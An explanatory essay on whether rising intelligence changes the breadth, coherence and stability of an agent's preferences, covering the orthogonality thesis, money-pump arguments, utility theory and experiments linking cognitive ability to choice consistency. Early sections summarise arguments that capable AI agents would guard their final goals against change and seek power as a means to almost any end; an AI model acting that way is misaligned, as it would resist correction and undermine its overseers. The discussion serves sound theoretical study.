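# Does greater intelligence broaden or destabilize an agent's preferences?

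## What the question asks

An agent's preferences are its dispositions to choose one thing over another. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have asked whether those dispositions change in some regular way as intelligence rises, and their answers conflict. Some of the conflict is real disagreement about people, animals and machines, but some arises because "change" can mean several things, and evidence for one kind of change is often mistaken for evidence about another.

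Suppose an agent, which could be a person or a program, buys the food for a household and at first considers only price and weight. Then it becomes much smarter. It might start to consider other things, such as how the hens lived or how far the tomatoes traveled. Its choices might become more consistent, so that it stops picking rice over pasta, pasta over potatoes and potatoes over rice. They might also become less consistent, now that it has more to weigh. Its goals might also change, from buying cheap food to buying healthy food.

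Greater intelligence could change the breadth, coherence or stability of an agent's preferences. Breadth is how many distinct kinds of things affect what the agent chooses. Coherence is how consistent its preferences are with each other at one time. Stability is how far its preferences stay the same over time, across contexts and after learning or further training. An agent that becomes more intelligent could gain breadth and lose coherence. It could also keep only the concerns it started with and pursue them without contradiction for the rest of its life.

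### Preferences, means and ends

A preference is a comparison, but scholars disagree about what lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that some take preferences to be states of mind and others take them to be only patterns in choices. Functionalists identify preferences by their role in producing behavior, whether in a human, an animal or a machine. None of the changes in the food buyer depends on whether it feels anything, so a disposition to choose is enough to count as a preference here.

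The best-known requirement of coherence is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that violate it form a cycle, like the one with rice, pasta and potatoes. If an agent can compare every pair of options in a finite list (ties allowed) and its preferences are transitive, then each option can be given a number so that preferred options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones. This assignment of numbers is called a utility function. For an agent that prefers rice to pasta and pasta to potatoes, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters. No numbers work for a cycle, because rice would need a higher number than itself. Coherence in this sense does not limit what an agent wants, so even an agent that wants only paperclips can have a utility function.

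An agent's preference is final if it wants something for its own sake, and instrumental if it wants something as a means to something else. In the encyclopedia's example, a person buys fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities. If they stop believing that, they may well stop buying it, but they still want healthy teeth.

The difference between instrumental and final preferences matters because a smarter agent finds more means to its ends. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives the example of an agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. As it grows more capable, it may seek out satellite images, tide tables and the goodwill of the local government. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more but to protect its final goals, because they are more likely to be achieved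 if the agent keeps them. The agent's instrumental preferences would then broaden and change while its final preference stayed narrow and fixed.

Another reason instrumental preferences are a poor guide to ends is that certain means, such as money or power, may serve almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default? (2025)* examines the claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power if they reasoned well about means. If the claim is right, two very capable agents could want many of the same things for entirely different ends.

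### Why breadth and coherence can move apart

Looking at triples of items is enough to tell whether an agent's preferences contain a cycle. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) note in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* that if the agent has chosen between every two items, with no ties, any cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do.

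Suppose each item stands for one kind of thing the agent cares about. There are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples among n items, so ten items have 120 triples and a hundred have 161,700. If 1% of triples are cycles in both cases, the agent with ten concerns has 1.2 cycles on average and the agent with a hundred has 1,617. The number of contradictions grows more than a thousandfold when the number of concerns grows tenfold, even though the rate of contradiction stays the same. Both agents are also far more consistent than one that chooses at random. The three pairs in a triple can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so an agent that flipped a coin for every pair would have cycles in a quarter of its triples, or about 40,000 with a hundred items.

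In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models, the programs behind chatbots, to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in under 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. But a list of 500 contains 20.7 million such sets, so a rate just under 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles.

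The assumption that the rate stays fixed as the list grows may not hold. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model of noisy choice in which the number of cycles grows only in proportion to the number of items, so going from ten items to a hundred would turn 1.2 cycles into 12. But in the paper's real data, where language models ranked homeless households for housing aid and emergency patients for treatment, a standard consistency score leveled off as the lists grew longer, roughly as it would with a constant rate. In either case, counting contradictions will make the broader agent look worse, and comparing rates is fairer.

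Broader preferences can also produce a cycle directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because the red ball is nicer and the other balls seem equally good. It prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one, which completes a cycle. An agent that noticed only red balls would prefer box 1 to box 2, would be indifferent about the rest, and would have no such cycle. A more discerning agent might also avoid the cycle, which depends on differences too small to notice, because an agent that could see all those differences and add them up would end with a single ranking. So it seems that greater intelligence could create or remove this cycle, depending on whether the agent notices new features or finer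 differences in the old ones.

Preferences can also be coherent without being stable, or the reverse. Pokharel and colleagues describe a hypothetical method that shuffles the candidates at random on each run and answers every comparison according to that order. Its answers are consistent within a run, but its ranking changes each time. A method that repeats the same cycles on every run is stable but incoherent. In their experiments on three models, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

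### The main positions

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal, even calculating the decimals of pi. He allows some exceptions. One is that a very unintelligent system may be unable to have complex motivations. This suggests that an agent needs a certain amount of intelligence to care about many things, even if no amount of intelligence forces it to.

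In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay highly intelligent for long. He defends a narrower version, that a highly intelligent agent can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must hold that for some goal, no efficient algorithm could pursue it, no training could instill it, and no human society could build an agent that had it, even with a million years to try.

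The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. As *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out, many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim. Two recent papers raise objections. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that strange combinations of goals and intelligence are logically possible, but argues that competition favors agents whose goals involve intelligence itself. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without such values would be overwhelmed by possibilities, having no sense of what is relevant. The point about shared texts seems right about how these models are formed, but it does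 not show that a model with more knowledge will have more values, or different ones.

Another view is that intelligence makes preferences more coherent. A smarter agent can notice that its choices contradict one another, and it has some reason to fix them, since a trader could exploit a cycle in its preferences to drain its money (a "money pump"). Mazeika and colleagues interpret their results this way, because the preferences of more capable language models contain fewer cycles and are fitted better by a utility function.

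Others expect that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behavior will look like the steady pursuit of any one goal. This is called the "hot mess" hypothesis. An agent that can entertain more considerations has more that can sway it, and more ways to make mistakes in acting on its goals.

A final view is that intelligence enlarges concern, an idea that goes back to Mill and Rawls on the higher faculties. In Heylighen's everyday example, someone buying a product may start with safety, beauty and sustainability, and on reflection will add price, reliability, bulk, the effort of getting it and the wish to support the seller. The list could keep growing, though many of these considerations are means rather than ends. A moral version of the view is very common. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants and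 found that people expect a more intelligent agent, human or artificial, to be more moral. In some of the studies, they told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. These results are evidence of what people believe, and Bostrom's paper is largely a warning against that belief.

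The positions conflict less than they seem to. One could accept that a clever agent can have any final goal, that clever agents tend to be coherent, and that the ones we actually meet tend to care about more things.

### What would count as evidence

"Intelligence" means different things in studies of people, animals and language models. In people it usually means cognitive ability, measured by tests such as Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. No single test suits a crow, a chimpanzee and an octopus, so comparisons between species rely on brain size or performance in particular tasks. Species also differ in their senses, diet and social life. In language models, intelligence means capability, or general performance on benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. A higher score may reflect a larger model, more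 data, different training or longer reasoning, and any of these could alter preferences by itself.

In the philosophers' sense, intelligence is efficiency at reaching goals, which is the term Armstrong prefers. Its link with coherence is then partly true by definition, because an agent that keeps undoing its own progress reaches fewer of its goals. A link between test scores and coherence, by contrast, would be an empirical finding. Most of these comparisons are also between different agents, whereas the food buyer was one agent that became smarter.

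A correlation between intelligence and some goal would not refute the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett make this point about today's AI systems. The more capable systems tend to match human moral judgments better, which they credit largely to deliberate safety training. Refuting the thesis would require a final goal that is simple enough to store but that no highly intelligent agent could have.

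If intelligence brings coherence, smarter agents should show a lower rate of cycles on the same items. A flat or rising rate would count against that claim, and a rising one would support the view that intelligence brings disorder. But a cycle may also come from decision errors, which are choices that depart from the agent's own preferences through noise, inattention or miscalculation. Repeating the choices helps distinguish these errors from cyclic preferences, because random errors tend to vary between attempts and cyclic preferences produce the same cycle again. A low rate means more in an agent that demonstrably cares about several things, since a buyer that always takes the cheapest item will never produce a cycle.

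A test of breadth varies one feature, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the agent's choice changes. To find out whether the concern is final, the test must also remove its links to the agent's other ends. If the food buyer knows that the hens' living conditions make no difference to taste, health, price or its own reputation, and it still pays more for the eggs of well-kept hens, then the hens probably matter to it for their own sake. If smarter buyers stop paying extra once those links are gone, they have only found more means to ends they already had.

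Judging whether preferences are stable requires comparing the same agent at different times and distinguishing changes in what it wants from changes in what it does. A buyer that stops buying eggs during a salmonella outbreak and resumes afterward has changed its purchases twice, but it has wanted a healthy household throughout.

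## Why inconsistent preferences can cost an agent

The best-known reason to expect smart agents to be coherent is that incoherent ones can lose money for nothing. Suppose the food buyer prefers rice to pasta, pasta to potatoes and potatoes to rice, and will pay $1 to swap a food for one it prefers. It starts with a sack of rice. A trader offers potatoes for the rice and $1, then pasta for the potatoes and $1, and then the original rice for the pasta and $1. The buyer accepts all three trades and ends up with the same sack of rice and $3 less. Since the buyer's preferences haven't changed, the trader can start again.

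Even an intelligent person could have preferences that can be exploited in this way. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic prefers the more prestigious of any two neighboring ranks because the pay gap is small, but prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor because that gap is $1,000. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can collect $60 over three changes and return the academic to the original offer.

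The money pump works only on full cycles, in which the agent strictly prefers each option to the next. Transitivity also rules out other patterns, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. A buyer might like rice and pasta equally, and pasta and potatoes equally, and still prefer rice to potatoes. That breaks transitivity, but the buyer has no reason to pay to swap foods it likes equally, so the trader can't charge for every step. Mongin discusses an attempt to extend the pump to such cases by replacing the foods with lotteries.

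### From avoiding cycles to maximizing utility

Lotteries also matter because an agent rarely knows exactly what its choices will bring. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries, such as a 70% chance of rice and a 30% chance of potatoes. They used conditions, or axioms, that usually appear today as these four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or likes them equally.
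- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and the same goes for any other odds.

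By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

Take a buyer whose preferences don't form a cycle, who ranks rice first, pasta second and potatoes last. Let rice have a utility of 1 and potatoes 0. By continuity, the buyer likes some gamble between rice and potatoes exactly as much as pasta. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of rice, pasta has a utility of 0.7. A coin flip between rice and potatoes has an expected utility of 0.5, so the buyer would rather have pasta. If the chance of rice were 90%, the buyer would rather gamble. Only the order of the utilities matters for choices without risk, but their spacing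 matters too when there is risk. For example, a buyer with the same ranking but a utility of 0.2 for pasta would take the coin flip.

The theorem links the axioms to a utility function, but it doesn't give a reason to satisfy them. Money-pump arguments are supposed to supply that reason. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that the conclusions of these arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. Gustafsson defends pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but finds only something close to a pump for continuity, the fourth axiom. An agent that would pay a cent to remove any risk of food poisoning, however tiny, violates continuity, and although it may overpay, it gets a little safety in return.

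### Can an agent with a cycle protect itself?

The buyer lost $3 partly because it treated every trade as its last, an objection raised in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*. If it knew the trader's plan, it could reason backward from the end. Once it held the pasta, it would pay to get the rice back, so accepting the pasta would leave it with rice and $3 less. It would rather pay $1 and keep the potatoes, so it would accept the potatoes, turn down the pasta and end with something it prefers to the rice it started with. This much foresight is enough to defeat the standard pump, and we would expect a smarter agent to have it.

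But some money pumps work on agents with foresight. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents one, and Gustafsson works through a version with three offers, in which accepting any offer ends the game. Suppose the food buyer holds rice. The trader first offers to end the game for $1, which would leave the buyer with its rice. If the buyer declines, the trader offers to swap the rice for pasta for free. If it declines again, the trader offers a free swap for potatoes. The buyer could keep its rice and its dollar by declining all three offers.

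A buyer that reasons backward will pay the dollar. It knows it would accept the potatoes, since it prefers them to rice. When the pasta comes up, its real choice would be between pasta and potatoes, and it would take the pasta. So at the start its real choice is between pasta and rice minus $1. It prefers the rice even at that price, so it pays $1 to protect itself from its own later choices. With one further assumption, about how small bonuses affect the buyer's preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the game until the buyer pays over $1,000,000.

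The buyer could still escape by deciding in advance to decline every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson argues that such resoluteness has its own problems as a theory of rational choice. But for predicting what capable agents will be like, whether an agent could be built to be resolute matters more than whether resoluteness is rational. If one could, a smarter agent might keep its cyclic preferences and stop losing money because of them.

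Memory can also help an agent avoid such losses, and it works best for agents whose preferences have gaps instead of cycles. Suppose the buyer has no preference between eggs from well-kept hens and eggs from a local farm. If it liked them equally, it would choose whichever was ten cents cheaper. But if it can't weigh the hens' welfare against buying locally, it may still have no preference after a ten-cent discount, and it violates completeness. A trader can try to exploit this by offering to swap the buyer's eggs from well-kept hens for local ones, then charging ten cents to swap them back. The buyer has nothing against either trade, so it accepts both.

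A buyer that remembers what it gave up can follow a simple rule: never accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the local eggs and refuses to buy back the original ones at a higher price. It never has to act against a preference, because it had none between the two kinds of eggs. This is why Thornley doubts that the threat of exploitation will force agents to have complete preferences. The money pump against incomplete preferences works only if the agent ignores its past choices, and Gustafsson does assume, for most of the book, that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. That may be a good principle of rationality, but a machine would lose no money by violating it, and keeping a record of past trades is not difficult.

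The same rule would also keep an agent with a cycle from losing money, but the agent would have to act against one of its preferences. After giving up rice for potatoes, the buyer would have to refuse pasta because it likes pasta less than rice, even though it likes pasta more than the potatoes it now holds. So the threat of exploitation seems to give an agent more reason to remove cycles than to fill gaps in its preferences, and a very intelligent agent might have no cycles but still be unable to compare many things.

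### Can behavior be incoherent at all?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, that requiring coherence doesn't rule out any behavior. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. The buyer who paid $3 for its own rice may have wanted an afternoon of trading that ended with rice. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, without being tricked by the airline. Even a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximizes some utility function, if it wants precisely those twitches. Shah concludes that knowing an agent maximizes expected utility doesn't tell us that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

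One reply is to limit how finely we may describe outcomes. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to prefer one to the other, so "rice" and "rice I could have kept for free" count as one outcome. This stops the buyer from explaining away its loss, but it requires us to decide first which preferences are rational. To predict an agent's behavior, we need to know which distinctions it actually cares about.

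Grace thinks the twitching creature has a reason to change if its actual preferences conflict and it can notice this and change. She accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behavior, and that an outsider may be able to make up a utility function for the creature, but she doesn't think this removes the creature's reason to change. In her more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence. But if it wanted its user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighed those wants differently in each decision, it has wasted money by its own standards.

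She compares this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is much more likely to drive off eventually. I find this the most persuasive part of the reply because it turns the dispute into one about mechanisms.

 

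### How strong is the pressure?

Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to coherence. The agent may fix its own preferences, its makers may fix them (or a selection process may favor more coherent designs), or coherent agents may outcompete it. None of these requires anyone to know expected utility theory. For example, training that scores a program on results will tend to give lower scores to a program that keeps returning to where it started. Grace guesses that a repaired agent will usually resemble its old self. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about twelve, and will not acquire an unrelated desire.

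She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. One reason may be that a given inconsistency seldom leads to a loss. To money-pump the food buyer, a trader must know about the buyer's cycle, have all three foods to offer, and think the scheme worth the effort. Such a trader might do better by lying about the quality of the rice, and even perfectly coherent preferences would not protect the buyer from that.

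Groups can also do well despite cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks rice first, then pasta, then potatoes. Bob ranks pasta first, then potatoes, then rice, and Carol ranks potatoes first, then rice, then pasta. Each of them is consistent, but if they vote on dinner, majorities prefer rice to pasta, pasta to potatoes, and potatoes to rice. The same can happen in companies whose boards vote by majority, and many of these companies survive in competitive markets. Either such cycles rarely cost them much, or voting has benefits that make up for it.

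Coherence has drawbacks too. An agent that takes fifty yes-or-no facts into account faces over a quadrillion possible situations, too many to check one by one when working out the expected utility of its options. It has to use shortcuts, which may conflict, and finding the conflicts takes effort that could go into learning about the world. Finding a cycle also doesn't show the agent how to fix it. The food buyer can reverse any one of its three preferences, and each choice puts a different food at the top. Grace doubts that a truly incoherent creature must want to reform by its own lights, though she suspects that most would.

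So the fact that someone could exploit a cycle of preferences doesn't prove that a smarter agent won't have it. It is more plausible that costly, common and easily noticed cycles tend to become rarer as agents become more capable, while obscure ones could last indefinitely. Whether more intelligent people, or more capable language models, actually choose more consistently has to be measured.

### What this means for the orthogonality thesis

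If more intelligent agents tend to have more coherent preferences, that counts against a strict version of the orthogonality thesis, on which every level of intelligence fits equally well with every set of goals. Critics argue that an agent of low intelligence will tend to have preferences far from the von Neumann-Morgenstern ideal, because approaching that ideal in a complicated world takes a lot of computation. A highly intelligent agent, they say, will tend to come close to it, because large inconsistencies would hinder it. On this view, intelligence and goals are related, but intelligent agents could still end up with different goals.

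The claim about low intelligence needs a qualification, because a buyer that always takes the cheapest item is coherent and needs almost no intelligence. But a simple agent can't easily care about many things in a complicated world and still be coherent. The claim about high intelligence depends on how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and it concerns the form of an agent's preferences more than their content. Bostrom's looser version of the thesis mostly still holds, since an agent can pursue paperclips or human happiness with equal consistency.

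Coherence at one time doesn't guarantee stability either. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about its pains like anyone else. Bostrom argues that such a man could still be excellent at planning and finding means to his ends. But on Monday he might pay to exchange a mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to change back. He loses money because his preferences change overnight, even if they contain no cycle on either day.

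Coherence also doesn't determine how many things an agent cares about. A buyer that looks only at price can satisfy all four axioms, and so can one that weighs price against taste, nutrition, the welfare of hens and farmers, and the distance the tomatoes traveled. If the second buyer discovers a cycle in its choices, it could remove the cycle by working out how much weight to give each concern, or by no longer caring about one of them, such as the hens.

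## Do more intelligent people choose more consistently?

People with higher cognitive ability tend to choose more consistently in experiments, but the tendency is weak and may not extend to everyday choices such as buying groceries. It also makes preferences harder to study, because people who make more mistakes can look as if they want different things.

### Measuring consistency with a budget

The food buyer's cycle came from comparing foods two at a time. Economists more often give people a budget and observe what they buy as prices change, which also shows how much an inconsistency costs. Suppose the food buyer has $60 a month for rice and pasta. In May, rice costs $2 a pound and pasta costs $1, and the buyer gets 25 pounds of rice and 10 of pasta. In June, rice costs $1 and pasta costs $2, and the buyer gets 10 pounds of rice and 25 of pasta.

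At May's prices, the June basket would have cost $45 (10 × $2 plus 25 × $1). The buyer could have bought it and kept $15, but chose the May basket. At June's prices, the May basket would have cost $45, and the buyer could again have kept $15, but chose the June basket. Unless its tastes changed between the two months, the buyer preferred each basket to the other.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this. If an agent buys basket A when it could have afforded basket B, this shows that it likes A at least as much as B. These comparisons can form a chain from A to B to C and so on. GARP requires that the agent never buy a basket later in the chain at prices where A would have been cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they maximize some continuous utility function in which more of a good is always better.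 The agent can have any tastes that fit this description and doesn't need language, so researchers have applied the same kind of test to animals.

An agent fails GARP whether its contradiction costs it a cent or half its income. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how bad the failure is. To calculate it, we shrink all the agent's budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. At 90%, the food buyer's budget is $54 each month, which would still buy the $45 basket it turned down with money left over, so the contradiction remains. At 75%, its budget is $45 and the basket would leave nothing over, so the contradiction disappears and the agent's CCEI is 0.75. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1, and the gap between 1 and an agent's score is an upper limit on the share of its budget that it wastes through inconsistency.

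A trader could turn this waste into profit by buying each basket in the month when it costs $45, storing it, and selling it to the food buyer in the month when it costs $60. The trader would make $30 on sales of $120, or 25%. This is a form of money pump, and some economists use the trader's profit as a separate measure of inconsistency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, found that this measure ranked people in almost the same order as the CCEI.

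In the usual experiment, the two goods are accounts, and a coin flip decides which of them pays out. Participants see a line on a graph showing the splits of points they can afford, and choose one. They repeat this for about two dozen other lines with different prices. A very cautious person puts the same number of points in each account and a gambler puts everything in the cheaper one, but both can score a perfect 1 for consistency.

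Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent across many choices. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, gave 33 people 108 such lines each while scanning their brains, and none satisfied GARP. But the median participant's CCEI was about 0.96, so that participant wasted at most about 4% of the budget. Simulated participants who chose at random wasted up to 52%.

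### Education, test scores and consistency

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran the coin-flip task with 1,182 adult members of a Dutch household panel, each of whom made 25 choices. Their average CCEI was 0.881, so the average participant wasted up to about 12% of their potential earnings. In a 2010 draft of the paper, they reported that people with little education wasted up to 2.6 percentage points more than highly educated people. The gap between people with low and high incomes was 3.3 points, and the gap between old and young people was 5.1.

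Among households with similar incomes and family structures, wealth was also 15–19% higher when the person who managed the money scored one standard deviation (a common measure of how much scores vary) higher on consistency. That is a large difference for a short game about coin flips, but it doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer. Education and income are also only rough guides to intelligence, and people with more schooling may choose more consistently because they find a graph of prices easier to read.

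Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, tested ability directly, in 686 Danish schoolchildren, nearly all aged 9 to 16, and 2,332 Danish adults aged 18 to 80. Everyone completed visual patterns like those in Raven's matrices. They also took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. One question for the children was what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. (The tempting answer is first.)

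The researchers measured consistency with price lists instead of budgets. In a typical price list, every row offers a choice between the same gamble, say a coin flip for $300, and a sure payment that rises from row to row. A consistent person takes the gamble while the payment is small, switches to the payment at some point and never switches back. Someone who takes a sure $50 over the gamble, but takes the gamble over a sure $60, has cyclical preferences, assuming they prefer $60 to $50. The list for adults used pairs of gambles with changing prizes, but the researchers scored it the same way.

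About 15% of the adults and 24% of the children switched more than once when choosing among risky options. Adults who scored one standard deviation higher on the pattern test were 4.6 percentage points less likely to do so, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive reflection were 5.6 points less likely. For children the reductions were 5 to 7 points, including in a separate list of choices about waiting four weeks for a larger reward. In *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) cite a similar result from about 670 students in Zurich, with a correlation of −0.21 between Raven's scores and switching more than once.

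An adult who scores one standard deviation above average on the pattern test has roughly a 10% chance of being inconsistent, compared with 15% for an average adult. But ability still leaves most of the variation unexplained. In Willadsen and colleagues' adult sample, sex and age accounted for 2.8% of the variation in who was inconsistent, and adding both tests raised this to 5.8%, though such figures tend to be low when the outcome is a yes or a no. Older adults were more often inconsistent, but this effect shrank by about half after adjusting for their lower scores on the pattern test.

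The link is weaker still when researchers measure consistency with GARP. Chen and colleagues gave the coin-flip task and seven Raven's questions to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China. Each additional correct answer was associated with a CCEI only 0.003 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers with higher Raven's scores were, however, more likely to respect stochastic dominance, the rule against taking an option when another is better whatever one's attitude to risk. Putting everything in the more expensive account violates this rule, because the two accounts are equally likely to pay and the same money would buy more points in the cheaper one. Someone who puts everything in the left-hand account every time breaks the rule whenever that account is the more expensive one, but still gets a perfect CCEI because their choices never contradict each other.

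### Two ways to fail at a plan

A stricter version of the CCEI penalizes violations of dominance as well as contradictions. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) compared it with Raven's scores for 256 participants in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham. The paper describes the two as correlated "but only mildly" and gives no coefficient.

The participants then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with partners whose consistency was similar to their own. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 48 units, and if both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so both had a reason to stay on good terms. The most consistent quarter of participants were not significantly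 more likely than the rest to cooperate in the first round, but by the end they were cooperating nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for the rest.

To find out why, the researchers matched each person's moves to simple strategies such as tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. A player following tit for tat makes a transition error by losing track of whether it now calls for cooperation, and an action error by knowing that it does but carelessly defecting. In the second half of the session, the most consistent quarter of players made action errors 2.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the others. Earlier experiments by Proto and colleagues (2022) had linked intelligence mainly to transition errors. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that intelligence helps people keep track of a plan and that consistency reflects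 the discipline to carry it out.

The division is probably less neat than that. The most consistent players also made about half as many transition errors as the others (1.8% against 3.8%), and the evidence about intelligence comes from different participants. But such a division would help explain why intelligence and consistency are only mildly correlated, since a clever person can understand a rule and still apply it carelessly.

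### When errors look like preferences

If less able people make more errors, they may seem to have different preferences even when they want the same things. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a test of ten choices between a safe option and a risky one. In seven of the ten, the risky option pays more on average. A person who cares only about the average payoff takes the risky option seven times, so anyone who takes it less often counts as risk averse. Someone who ignores the options and flips a coin will take it about five times, and so will be classed as risk averse even though their choices express no attitude to risk.

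Milder carelessness has the same effect. Suppose two people both want to take the risky option in exactly those seven cases, but one chooses at random a tenth of the time and the other half the time. On average, the first will take the risky option 6.8 times and the second 6 times, so the second will seem more cautious. The bias reverses if the risky option is better in only three of the ten choices, because the more careless person will then take it 4 times on average instead of 3 and seem bolder.

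Andersson and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with data from the Danish experiment that Willadsen and colleagues later used. They compared a price list that made people who chose at random look cautious with one that made them look bold. People with lower ability seemed more risk averse on the first list and more risk seeking on the second. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues later combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. They attribute the apparent links in individual studies to the design of those studies' tests. On this view, which they call the error hypothesis, intelligence reduces mistakes but does not change attitudes to risk.

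Other evidence suggests that some of the differences are real. Lilleholt (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, reviewed a larger set of studies. In the 97 studies that involved only possible gains, with 90,723 participants, more able people were slightly less risk averse. If the error hypothesis explained this link, the link should depend on how many of a test's choices favored the risky option, but Lilleholt found that none of the test features examined had a consistent influence. It is hard to say which review is right, because Lilleholt included experiments in which people learn the odds by trial and error and Mechera-Ostrovsky's team did not.

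Ability may also go with a stronger dislike of losses. Lilleholt cites Burks and colleagues (2009) and Chapman and colleagues (2018), who found that more able people took more risks when they could only win money but fewer when they could also lose some. Refusing favorable gambles because of a possible loss is the usual sign of loss aversion, in which losing $10 matters more to a person than gaining $10. Carelessness may not seem to explain this pattern, because it would have to make the same people look too cautious in one test and too bold in another.

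Carelessness can shift people's results in opposite directions on two tests if careful people typically answer those tests differently. Suppose careful people take seven out of ten gambles that can only win, but only three out of ten that can lose. Someone who chooses at random takes five of each, so they look more cautious than careful people in the first test and less loss averse in the second. Repeating the questions would help show whether carelessness explains the results, as would estimating each person's error rate along with their tastes. Lilleholt combined 41 studies of gambles that could either win or lose and found no overall link between ability and willingness to take them.

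Even a real difference in risk-taking would not show that intelligent people have different ends. They may more often see a small gamble as one of many they will face in life. Someone who expects to be offered hundreds of favorable gambles has good reason to accept them, because the losses will be spread among a larger number of gains. If two people wanted money equally but only one noticed this, only their instrumental preferences would differ. The same might be true of patience, which some studies cited by Willadsen and colleagues have also linked to ability.

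### Are inconsistent choices mistakes?

The error hypothesis fits what is known about the sources of inconsistency. When Kurtz-David and colleagues scanned people's brains, they found that more severely inconsistent choices came with more activity in some of the regions that tracked how much a person valued the chosen option. They suggest that the brain's estimates of value fluctuate from moment to moment, much as its responses to the same sight or sound do. If so, someone with perfectly coherent tastes could still choose inconsistently now and then.

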